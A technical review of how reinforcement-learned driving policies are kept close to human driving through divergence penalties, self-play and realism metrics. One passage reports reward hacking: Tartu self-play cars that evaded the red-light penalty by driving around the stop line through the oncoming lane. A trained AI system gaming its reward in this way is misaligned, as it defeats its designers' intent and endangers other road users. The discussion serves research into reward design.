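# Keeping reinforcement-learned driving close to human driving: divergence penalties and concurrent imitation

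## Imitation, reinforcement learning and simulated driving

A self-driving car must choose, many times a second, how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Machine learning has two main ways to produce a rule for making these choices. Imitation learning copies recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning lets a simulated car act, scores what happens, and makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have started to combine the two because a car that learns from scores alone can drive competently but in ways other road users do not expect.

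*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a recorded case in which a car waiting to pull out into a street accelerates only once it is clear that an approaching car is slowing down to turn off. Most drivers would do the same, but a car that has learned only to reach its destination without crashing has no reason to wait if it can fit through the gap. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows this contrast in simulation. Its reward-trained car drives through narrow gaps in moving traffic, while a car that was also penalised for straying from human driving waits for the others to pass. Even if the gap is wide enough, pulling out is a problem because the approaching driver expects the waiting car to stay where it is.

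### Copying human drivers

A policy is the function that turns what a driving agent observes into probabilities over its possible actions. The notation π(a | o) means the probability that policy π gives to action a after observation o. In most of the work described here, the observation is a list of numbers describing the agent's speed, the positions of nearby vehicles, pieces of road edge and the destination, rather than a camera image. The actions are usually chosen from a grid of discrete control values. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, divide acceleration into 21 levels and steering into 31, which gives 651 possible actions at each moment.

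The simplest way to get a policy from human data is behavioural cloning (BC), which means training it by supervised learning to give high probability to the actions human drivers took. The loss, summed over all recorded pairs of observation and action, is

BC loss = − Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

If the recorded driver waited, a policy that gave waiting a probability of 0.9 adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, to the loss, while one that gave it 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the total loss. Recordings contain positions but not pedal movements, so before training, researchers infer the action that would have produced the motion between each pair of successive positions.

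A large part of cloning's appeal is that it needs no definition of good driving, but it has a well-known weakness when the policy actually drives. Training is open loop, meaning that each observation comes from the recording, so a slightly wrong prediction has no effect on the next observation. In closed loop, each action changes the situation the policy faces next. A heading error of one degree at 10 metres a second puts the car about 1.4 metres off line after eight seconds if nothing corrects it. The recorded drivers were rarely that far off line, so the policy has few examples of how to get back, and its next action is likely to be worse. Ross and colleagues gave the standard account of this compounding error in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). One mistake can lead to observations completely unlike those in the demonstrations,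 where further mistakes are more likely. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets is called covariate shift.

A policy that predicts human actions well can still drive poorly. Cornelisse and colleagues cloned a policy from 30 hours of driving and tested it on new scenes. On average, about 95% of its actions were within five grid steps of the recorded ones. But when it controlled a vehicle in such scenes, with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only about two thirds of them. Some of the failures may come from situations the 30 hours didn't cover rather than from accumulated drift. Either way, high open-loop accuracy is weak evidence that a policy can drive.

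### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning avoids this kind of covariate shift because the policy trains in closed loop, on the consequences of its own actions. After each step the simulator returns a number, the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues use a very simple reward: +1 for coming within two metres of the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It has no term for lanes, following distance or courtesy.

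Training aims to maximise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is set just below 1, at 0.99 in those experiments. Discounting keeps the sum manageable over long horizons, but it also favours arriving early, even when the reward has no term for speed. With ten steps a second, a reward of 1 for reaching the destination after four seconds is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, at the start of the scene. After eight seconds it is worth about 0.45.

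Most of the work described here uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of driving with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it turned out than expected. It then raises the probability of the better actions and lowers that of the worse ones. A single batch is noisy, and a big change based on it could ruin a working policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and clips the objective so that an improvement adds nothing further once the ratio leaves a narrow band. Cornelisse and colleagues set the band at 0.8 to 1.2. If pulling out had a probability of 0.50 and worked well, raising it to 0.60 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing for that sample. The objective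 takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped values, so a change that makes matters worse still counts in full. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the formula and describes its purpose as removing the strong incentive to push the current policy away from the old one.

Clipping in PPO limits how far the policy moves from its previous version in one update. It does not keep driving human-like, because these changes can add up over thousands of updates and take the policy very far from anything a person would do.

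### Who drives the other cars

A simulated car needs traffic around it. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained also control the other road users. The idea comes from games such as chess and Go, where an improving player always has an equally strong opponent. The copies start out driving almost at random and improve together, and controlling them requires no human data. They also adapt to one another, which is a problem when the policy later meets a driver who isn't a copy.

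Log replay puts the policy among recorded traffic instead. The other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the tested car. Their driving is realistic as long as the tested car stays near where the original car was, but if it stops somewhere unexpected, a replayed car will drive into the back of it. Log replay tests also differ slightly between papers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky have their policy control a randomly chosen vehicle in each scene, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues control the car that made the recording, so the collision rates in the two papers are not directly comparable. Neither test involves a live human driver, and nearly everything known about how well these policies drive among people comes from recordings or modelled traffic.

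Reinforcement learning needs an enormous amount of practice, often billions of steps, and that has shaped the simulators. Photorealistic ones such as CARLA are too slow for training on this scale, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), so researchers have turned to abstract ones that represent the world as vehicles and lanes. Three matter here:

- Nocturne, by Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022), in *Nocturne*, is a two-dimensional simulator that shows each agent only what a driver in its position could see. It runs at about 2,000 steps a second.
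- GPUDrive, by Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, moves the simulation onto graphics processors and exceeds a million raw steps a second, though training with it is much slower than that.
- PufferDrive is a rebuilt GPUDrive that trains at about 320,000 steps a second on one consumer graphics card.

*PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training agents to reach 80% of their destinations takes about 48 hours in Nocturne, 1.7 hours in GPUDrive and four minutes in PufferDrive.

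### The Waymo recordings

All three simulators can take their scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo released in 2021. Ettinger and colleagues built it from 574 hours of 20-second recordings by Waymo's sensor-equipped cars in six American cities. They searched a far larger archive for interactions such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns (turns across traffic that no signal is stopping), so the scenes are busier than ordinary driving. They then cut the recordings into scenes of about nine seconds, sampled ten times a second. The first second usually serves as context and the remaining eight as the task.

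Each scene gives a simulator a map of lanes, road edges, stop signs and crosswalks, along with the position, heading and speed of every road user the recording car could detect. The simulator starts each vehicle at its first recorded position and uses its last recorded position as its goal. A policy can therefore train on real roads and traffic layouts without any human actions. A driver who kept moving took the whole scene to reach the goal, so a policy that gets there in half the time is driving much faster than the person did.

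In the conversion, Vinitsky and colleagues removed pedestrians and cyclists. They also left out every scene with a traffic light, because the recording car often did not capture enough signals to determine their state. Labelling errors put about 3% of vehicles on a path that crosses an impassable road edge, and Nocturne replays the recorded movements of those vehicles.

Some of the driving that these experiments count as human was probably autonomous. Cornelisse and Vinitsky, like Cornelisse and colleagues, clone only the recording car, because its own track is cleaner than the tracks it estimates for everyone else. The 2026 paper describes that track as manual driving by an expert, but Waymo's web page for its open datasets describes the data as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous operation. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic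 Behavioral Modeling?*, go further and treat the recording cars' tracks as mostly the output of Waymo's software from before 2021. Waymo is in the best position to know, and without labels nobody outside the company can separate the two kinds of driving.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the Waymo recordings with driverless robotaxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023. The Waymo data contained too few short headways (the time gap to the vehicle in front) and too few cases of abrupt braking. One likely cause is that Waymo smooths the tracks afterwards, using later frames to correct earlier ones. The comparison is imperfect because the software, cities and measuring equipment differed. If the finding holds, a policy cloned from these tracks would learn calmer driving than occurs on real streets.

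### Simulated traffic and the car's own planner

One use for human-like policies is to provide believable traffic when a company tests its car in simulation. Replayed traffic cannot react, and the simple rule-based drivers in many simulators react but tend to get stuck in complicated interactions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky designed their policies to provide more believable traffic. Aggressive agents can also be useful in simulation. Kazemkhani and colleagues describe their reward-trained agents as extremely aggressive about reaching their goals, and suggest using them to test how a car copes with unfamiliar behaviour.

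The second job is to drive the car itself, as its planner. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) from Waymo, Google and Berkeley argue that a planner trained on reward alone may be technically safe but unnatural, and may struggle to make progress where it has to coordinate with people. The two jobs call for somewhat different policies. Good simulated traffic should include drivers who tailgate and brake late, because the tested car will meet them, but the planner itself should do neither. A result for one job therefore does not necessarily carry over to the other, even when the training method is the same.

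### Putting a number on the difference between two policies

To hold a policy close to human driving during training, developers need a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For a single observation, with one policy as the human reference, it is

KL(reference, policy) = Σ reference(a) × ln [ reference(a) / policy(a) ]

where the sum runs over all possible actions. Go back to the car waiting to pull out and allow it two actions. The reference, a model of human driving, gives waiting 0.9 and going 0.1. The policy in training gives each 0.5. Then

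KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match exactly, and it rises steeply as the policy stops doing something people usually do. If the policy chose to go 99 times in 100, the divergence would be about 3.8. Swapping the reference and the policy in the original example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so the order matters.

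If the reference put all its probability on the action the driver took, the formula would reduce to −ln policy(a), the behavioural cloning loss for that action. A reference model also assigns probabilities to actions the driver did not take, and it can be used in situations that no recording contains. How useful its probabilities are there depends on how well the model handles unfamiliar situations, where cloned policies tend to be weak.

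## Why driving trained on reward departs from human driving

Under the sparse reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used in 2026, a car that reverses all the way to its destination earns the same +1 as one that drives normally. So does a car that drives on the wrong side of the road, as long as it hits nothing. They call this reward underspecification, meaning that many ways of driving earn the same score and nothing in the reward leads training to the human one. Their simulator stops cars from sliding sideways and caps acceleration and braking at 8 metres per second squared, about as hard as an emergency stop, but it doesn't otherwise limit how roughly a policy can drive.

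Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that if a designer leaves an outcome out of the reward, the car is neither rewarded nor penalized for it. A car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort can brake and accelerate hard without being penalized for the discomfort.

Such a reward does not pull a policy back towards human driving once it has moved away. Cornelisse and colleagues trained regularised agents, which were penalised for diverging from a cloned human reference, and unregularised agents, which were not. Both became about equally good at reaching their goals and avoiding collisions. But the unregularised agents' KL divergence from the reference kept rising throughout training, even after their task performance had levelled off. One possible reason is that return can keep rising after the success rate levels off, because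 discounting gives a car that has mostly stopped crashing a higher return if it arrives sooner.

However, rising KL divergence doesn't always mean stranger driving. If the human reference waits 90% of the time, KL(reference, policy) is about 0.37 both for a policy that waits 99.9% of the time and for one that waits 50% of the time. Policies usually become more certain as they train, which could explain some of the increase. Measurements of the cars' paths and speeds are better evidence of strange driving.

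### Discounting and haste

Unregularised agents finish a scene in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while regularised agents take 64 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the faster car receives about 30% more discounted reward for the same journey. Cornelisse and colleagues contrast this with human drivers, who want to arrive on time but don't usually try to arrive as soon as possible.

They also compared each car's position with the recorded driver's and split the error into two parts. Lateral error is the distance from the car to the nearest point on the path the person drove. Longitudinal error is how far the car is ahead of or behind the person along that path at the same moment. A car that follows the person's exact path at twice the speed has no lateral error, but its longitudinal error grows every second.

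| | Unregularised | Regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to finish | 38 | 64 |
| Longitudinal error | 13.33 m | 5.56 m |
| Lateral error | 2.39 m | 1.27 m |

The reward-trained car departs from human driving mostly in its pace. It takes roughly the route a person would but reaches each point far too soon. This makes sense because the road edges and the destination largely determine the route, but nothing determines the speed. The lateral error usually comes from swerving around replayed traffic, which a slower car often wouldn't need to do.

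This comparison shows that regularisation slows the car down, but it doesn't show that discounting causes the haste, since both kinds of agent trained with the same discount factor. Other parts of the task may also favour speed. For example, a car leaves the scene when it reaches its goal, so arriving early gives it less time to crash. Regularisation only partly corrects the haste, since a recorded driver who stayed in view for the whole nine-second scene took about 90 steps to reach the same point.

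### Conventions that people do not use

Some rules of the road are right only because everyone else follows them. Two cars that meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, but they crash if they choose differently. Each safe arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning neither driver can do better by changing alone. In a two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, because any of them holds up against every opponent. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, explain that this guarantee does not hold when players have to coordinate. A strategy can then work perfectly with the partners it trained with and fail with anyone else.

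They showed this in a very simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, the agents learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. Agents scored well with partners from their own run, but when one of them joined nine agents that used the other convention, its reward fell. Adding just 20 observed actions to the training, two from each driver, was enough for an agent to learn the convention of the group it was about to join. Twenty actions are far too few to clone a usable driver, but the agent learned to navigate and avoid collisions through self-play and needed the observed actions only to choose between the two conventions.

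Self-play can also fail to find a convention. In another of their games, two agents can collect plants worth 1 point or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts too, which rarely happens early in training. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. Human driving habits that help only once most drivers share them could be just as hard to learn through self-play.

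The same problem appears in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need one another's support to conquer territory. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play to train an agent called DORA in a version where players communicate only through their moves. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, a single agent trained on human data lost badly against six DORA agents, but a single DORA agent did no better than average against six agents trained on human data. Through self-play, DORA had learned a radically different equilibrium from the one in human games. Later work, including *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), dealt with this by penalising divergence from a model of human play.

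In scenes built from Waymo recordings, the cars start in their recorded lanes, so there is probably little doubt about which side of the road to drive on. Who goes first at a junction is less settled. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained drivers by self-play on a map of Tartu in Estonia. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line, in which the cars would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the cars changed which one went first in only one encounter.

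The Tartu cars had a working way to decide which went first, and it seems to have had nothing to do with the line that human drivers rely on. This is harmless when every car is a copy of the same policy, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not be ready to brake when it pulled out.

### Training among copies

An agent trained in self-play meets only drivers that react exactly as it does. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest that such agents may learn to drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times would allow. A gap that is safe when the approaching car brakes immediately and by the right amount may be unsafe when a person is driving that car.

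Their results fit this explanation. When their unregularised PPO policy controlled every vehicle in unseen scenes, its collision rate was 8.9%. When it controlled one vehicle among replayed human traffic, the rate rose to 27.3%. The share of vehicles leaving the road rose only from 5.9% to 7.0%, which suggests that the policy could still follow the road and that the added collisions came mostly from its interactions with other drivers.

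Replayed cars cannot brake, so part of the increase is an artefact of the test. A policy cloned from human driving had a collision rate of about 14% with either kind of traffic, but this is only a rough check because cloned policies also make poor partners for one another. Agents that trained against replayed traffic collided in 19.5% of the replay tests, which was still high but well below 27.3%. The reward in these experiments also had no collision penalty. A car that crashed lost only the +1 it might have earned, so it had little incentive to avoid risky gaps.

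The 2026 experiments used a collision penalty and far more training, and the unregularised policy was much safer. It still collided nearly three times as often among replayed traffic (2.7% of tests) as in self-play (1.0%). More training made collisions rarer but did not remove this gap, which regularisation narrows.

The Tartu cars also relied too much on cooperation. In CARLA, where simple rules control the other traffic, they sometimes pulled out to overtake when a car was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road.

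### GIGAFLOW: human-looking driving without human data

A serious alternative to using human data is to put more of what we want into the reward and make the simulated traffic more varied. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took this approach furthest in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built a simulator, GIGAFLOW, and trained a policy in it with a nine-term reward and no human trajectories.

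| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | Fixed at 1 |
| Collision | Any collision, plus 0.1 for each metre a second of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Hard acceleration, braking or cornering, and sudden changes in them | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Following the lane's direction and staying near its centre | Small, random |
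| Speed | Moving forward along the lane | Small, fixed |
| Reversing | Driving backwards | Small, random |
| Red light | Crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Every step on which the car is not standing still | Tiny, fixed |

The simulator draws random reward weights separately for each agent at the start of an episode. The policy receives the weights of the agent it is driving, but not those of the others. Some drivers are therefore cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. They all use the same neural network, but one driver's behavior is not a reliable guide to another's. The researchers also made up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Their stated aim was a defensive driver that doesn't need other people's cooperation to stay safe.

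The GIGAFLOW researchers also gave the policy less reason to hurry. Their discount factor is 0.999 for each 0.3-second step, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of future reward by about 3%. With the factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second that Cornelisse and colleagues use, the same wait would reduce it by about 63%. Even with GIGAFLOW's discount factor, the policy would gain more by running a long enough red light and taking the penalty than by waiting, so the researchers limited red lights in training to ten seconds. They report that the trained policy also waits at much longer ones.

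During training, up to 150 agents shared each of 38,400 simulated worlds. Together they drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. Some skills appeared only late in training, such as merging reliably when an accident blocks several lanes. The agents also learned zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes take turns, although the reward has no term for them.

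The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 93 on CARLA's test routes, against a previous best of 90, and 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities. In 44,097 Waymo scenes it had 187 collisions, and after reviewing them all the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. It reached 0.62 on the Waymo realism score, which statistically compares simulated with recorded driving, placing it above several models trained on human data. About 0.02 of that score came from adding random noise to the cars' positions to mimic sensor error.

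GIGAFLOW is strong evidence that a policy can become very robust without human data, but much weaker evidence that such a policy fits in with human drivers. In the benchmarks built from recordings, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, setting each one's speed mainly from the gap to the car ahead. In CARLA, the other traffic followed scripted rules. The figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents comes from a test in which every car ran a copy of the policy, set to drive cautiously. Copies share the same conventions, so that test can't show whether the policy relies on conventions that people don't use.

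GIGAFLOW's car also still drove somewhat faster than the recorded drivers, covering 7% more distance in the same time in the Waymo scenes, according to benchmark results that Sisask and colleagues reproduce. This modest excess suggests that better reward design can remove much of the rush seen in cars trained on the minimal reward. The 38-step figure from Cornelisse and colleagues describes an agent trained on that minimal reward, so it doesn't represent reward-trained driving in general.

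### How far reward design can go

Rewards are hard to get right, which is the main objection to this route. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that at least 13 rewarded both the outcomes that mattered and behaviour the designer thought would help, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Encouraging such behaviour can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned that way may suit one learning algorithm and one set of roads, but its performance elsewhere is unknown.

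Knox and colleagues also compared the rewards for a trip that ends in a crash halfway and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could check gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine still scored driving higher at 2,000 times their rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

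Newer rewards also do badly on this second test. With +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips. At GIGAFLOW's most cautious setting, a crash at 10 metres a second loses 4 points and reaching the destination earns 1, so driving breaks even at one crash in five trips, ignoring waypoints and the smaller terms. Both policies crash far less often than these break-even rates, because a safe trip scores higher than a crash under either reward.

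The weights start to matter when the safer action takes longer. Suppose a car's destination lies just beyond a gap in traffic, and taking the gap would end in a crash one time in twenty. Under the +1 and −1 reward with a discount factor of 0.99, going now is worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. Waiting three seconds (30 time steps) for a completely safe gap is worth only 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so the policy that maximises reward takes the first gap.

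A large collision penalty early in training can teach a car that the safest thing is not to move. Lerer and Peysakhovich had this problem even in their grid game, and had to phase the penalty in over the first half of training. GIGAFLOW partly solves the tuning problem by randomizing the reward weights, so that training covers a range of penalties. The developer still has to choose the reward terms, the weight ranges and, after training, the final setting.

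In the Tartu experiments, Sisask and colleagues based their reward closely on GIGAFLOW's, but their policies scored about 30 on the CARLA test routes, where GIGAFLOW scored 93. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy. Most came from a difference between their definition of a violation and CARLA's, but in 16% of the violations the car had driven around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where there was no line to cross and so no penalty. This is a clear case of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. GIGAFLOW had very few red-light violations, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why, since as far as they can tell its red-light penalty worked in much the same way.

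That failure doesn't prove that reward design is hopeless, because the Tartu networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, had far less training, and weren't trained on CARLA's maps. Research without human data also continues. *SHRED* (2026), for instance, trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together with separate rewards and movement models for each, whereas GIGAFLOW uses one vehicle model for all three. But *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to putting self-play policies on real roads.

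Some human conventions are difficult to express as a reward. A programmer can easily detect a collision or a red light, but Sisask and colleagues report that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way at a junction. They suggest learning that kind of behaviour from human data instead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues propose combining large-scale self-play with imitation, and choosing GIGAFLOW's reward weights to bring its driving closer to that of a recorded driver.

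## How closeness to human driving is measured

It is hard to tell whether combining self-play with human data makes a policy drive more like a person, because a recording shows what one driver did, and other drivers in the same situation might have done something else. Existing measures handle this in different ways, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

### Distance from the recorded path

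The simplest measure is average displacement error (ADE), the distance between the simulated car and the recorded car at the same moment, averaged over the scene:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖

Here pₜ is the simulated position at step t, qₜ is the recorded position and T is the number of steps. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the ADE was 14.1 metres for the unregularised car and 5.9 metres for the regularised car.

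Average displacement error (ADE) does not distinguish a difference in timing from a difference in route. A car that follows the recorded path at the recorded speed of 10 metres a second, but sets off one second late, has an ADE of 10 metres even though its driving would look normal to an observer. Splitting the error into lateral and longitudinal parts distinguishes the two. But both parts compare the car with a single driver, so a car that overtakes where the recorded driver stayed back gets a large error even if many people would have overtaken.

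A common remedy is minADE, which counts only the error of the closest of several simulated runs. This allows for different reasonable choices, but a model can get a good minADE from one realistic run and 31 unrealistic ones.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) measured several kinds of simulated driver in 1,000 busy scenes from the Waymo recordings. The realism score in the table is the Waymo score explained below, and higher scores are better.

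| Driver | ADE | minADE | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0 m | 0 m | 0.80 |
| SMART, trained on recordings | 3.74 m | 1.72 m | 0.74 |
| Self-play, set to drive cautiously | 14.13 m | 14.13 m | 0.68 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 7.36 m | 7.36 m | 0.67 |
| Self-play, simple reward | 6.47 m | 3.69 m | 0.64 |
| Random actions | 33.95 m | 32.53 m | 0.41 |

The cautious driver ends up more than twice as far from the recorded path as the self-play driver with the simple reward, yet it scores higher on realism. It drives slowly, so it falls further behind the recorded car every second, but its speeds and its distances from other cars are more like those in the recordings.

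Displacement error also depends on what the agent knows about its destination. A goal set at the recorded driver's last position largely reveals whether the driver turned. An agent without a goal may reasonably go straight where the driver turned and end the scene tens of metres away. Displacement errors are therefore comparable only between agents that have the same information.

### Agreement with human actions and with a reference

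Another measure is action agreement, the share of recorded moments at which the policy's preferred action matches the driver's. Agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. For the policy that Cornelisse and colleagues cloned from 30 hours of driving, agreement falls from about 95% to 53% if only exact matches count.

Agreement also gives every moment the same weight, although most moments in driving are easy. A policy could match the driver at 88 of the 90 steps in a scene and pull out in front of someone at the other two. This may partly explain why agreement predicts driving ability so poorly. A policy cloned from half an hour of data was within five steps 87% of the time, not far below the 30-hour policy, but it completed only 37% of the replay tests without a failure, compared with 67% for the 30-hour policy.

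KL divergence from a reference policy compares the probabilities of all actions, not only the preferred one, and, as *SPACeR* points out, it needs no recording of what happened next. However, it measures distance from an imperfect model of people, so a policy that drives better than the reference has to diverge from it somewhere. Using KL to judge a regularised policy is also somewhat circular, because training directly reduces it. A low value confirms that the penalty worked, but the driving still needs an independent check.

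### How the Waymo realism score works

The most widely used independent check comes from *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (WOSAC) by Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023). The goal is for simulated traffic to do things about as often as real traffic does, without having to reproduce any particular recording. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, each recorded situation has only one recorded future. But a simulator can run the same situation many times, so WOSAC builds a distribution from the simulated runs and measures how likely the recorded outcome is under it.

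1. The model receives the map and one second of recorded movement. It then simulates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users, 32 times over.
2. For each road user, the scoring program calculates nine features in three groups. The kinematic group contains speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate. The interactive group contains distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether a collision occurred. The map group contains distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road.
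3. For each road user and feature, the program pools the values from all 80 time steps and all 32 runs into a histogram, which shows what share of the simulated values fell in each range.
4. It looks up the share for each recorded value and takes the geometric mean over the scene: score = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p(recorded value at step t)].
5. It averages these scores over road users and scenes, then combines the nine features in a weighted average.

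If a recorded car spent half the scene in a speed range that contains 40% of the simulated values, and the other half in a range that contains 10%, its speed score is √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.2. If all 32 runs copied the recording exactly, each range would contain half the simulated values and the score would be 0.5. So even a perfect copy does not score 1, which is why recorded driving gets 0.80 in the table above.

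Collisions and leaving the road are scored differently, because each run gets a single yes or no for each. If the recorded car did not collide, the collision score is essentially the share of the 32 runs in which the simulated car did not collide either.

The weights have changed. Montali and colleagues gave collisions and leaving the road each twice the weight of any other feature, so together they made up about 36% of the total. *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, a 2025 blog post by Cornelisse, examines a later version in which those two features make up 50% and the four kinematic features 20%. Waymo's 2025 version also checks whether cars run red lights. Scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, the winner of the 2023 challenge scored 0.517, less than the simple self-play driver in the table, but Distelzweig and colleagues scored that driver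 with the 2024 version.

### Good driving with a low score

*SPACeR* describes several cases in which the score penalises sensible driving. In one, the recorded car turned into a car park while the simulated car continued along the road. The simulated car never crossed the kerb, but it got a low map score because its distances from the road edge didn't match the recorded ones. In another, sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to overlap, so the simulated cars got a low collision score for not colliding. In a third, a recorded car touched the road edge, and staying on the road scored near zero.

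Labelling errors are common. Cornelisse checked 5,000 Waymo scenes and found an apparent collision in 4.2% of the recorded tracks and an apparent departure from the road in 16.3%. Since the recordings show ordinary driving, almost all the collisions must be labelling errors. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver that followed every recorded path but never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard at the time. In scenes without these errors, recorded driving scored 0.82 and random driving scored 0.454.

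The errors probably explain only part of the gap between 0.72 and 0.82. With each of the two features weighted at 25%, error rates of 4.2% and 16.3% would lower the perfect driver's score by about 0.05. The rest may come from differences between the two sets of scenes, or from noisier tracks that those rates leave out.

The errors also don't make it worthwhile for a policy to collide at random. Suppose a recorded car appears to collide with probability p, and the policy collides in a share q of its runs. Its expected collision score is

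pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 0.04, a policy that never collides scores 0.96, and one that collides in 4% of its runs scores about 0.92. Colliding raises the score only where an error is more likely than not, for example when two recorded cars already overlap in the first second. A model trained on the recordings might learn to recognise such cases. For most other policies, the errors lower the score but don't change which behaviour scores best.

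More fundamentally, the score favours the most common choice because it averages likelihoods across scenes. In the car park example, if one driver in ten turns in, a model that always goes straight on has a higher expected score than one that turns in on a tenth of its runs, although the second matches people better. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods would instead favour the model with the right proportions.

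The score also doesn't measure timing. A driver who waits four seconds for a gap and then drives for four seconds has the same speed histogram as one who drives for four seconds and then stops for four. The speed features therefore don't show whether a driver waits for the right moment, which is a large part of driving considerately. The two drivers' distances to other cars may differ, but the score pools those over time as well.

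Cornelisse found a similar problem with collisions, which the score counts at most once per run. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs lowered the score of recorded driving from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single run barely changed it. Cornelisse proposes treating safety as a separate requirement and measuring behaviour such as yielding and the gaps drivers accept.

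### A more realistic model that collides more

Safety needs its own measure because the policy with the best realism score isn't always the safest. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their self-play policies with SMART, a model that learns from recordings to predict each road user's next short movement. *SPACeR* uses SMART as a reference. Cornelisse and colleagues tested a version trained on the full Waymo training set and then fine-tuned in closed loop to keep its simulated driving near the recorded paths. The regularised policy in the table used half an hour of human driving.

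| | SMART, fine-tuned | Regularised self-play | Unregularised self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| All collisions, replayed traffic | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Collisions among copies of itself | 6.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

SMART can collide more often and still score higher because collisions are too rare to affect the total much. Even with a weight of 25%, the difference between collision rates of 6.1% and 0.2% changes the score by only about 0.015, which SMART can offset with more realistic speeds and acceleration. SMART was also trained to predict recorded movement, which is close to what the score measures.

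The comparison may understate SMART's realism, because the self-play cars receive the recorded driver's final position, while SMART receives only the map and the movements so far. However, a collision rate of 6.1% in scenes of about nine seconds is far higher than on real roads. Montali and colleagues note that good simulated traffic should include some crashes and near misses, because real traffic does, but 6.1% is much too high.

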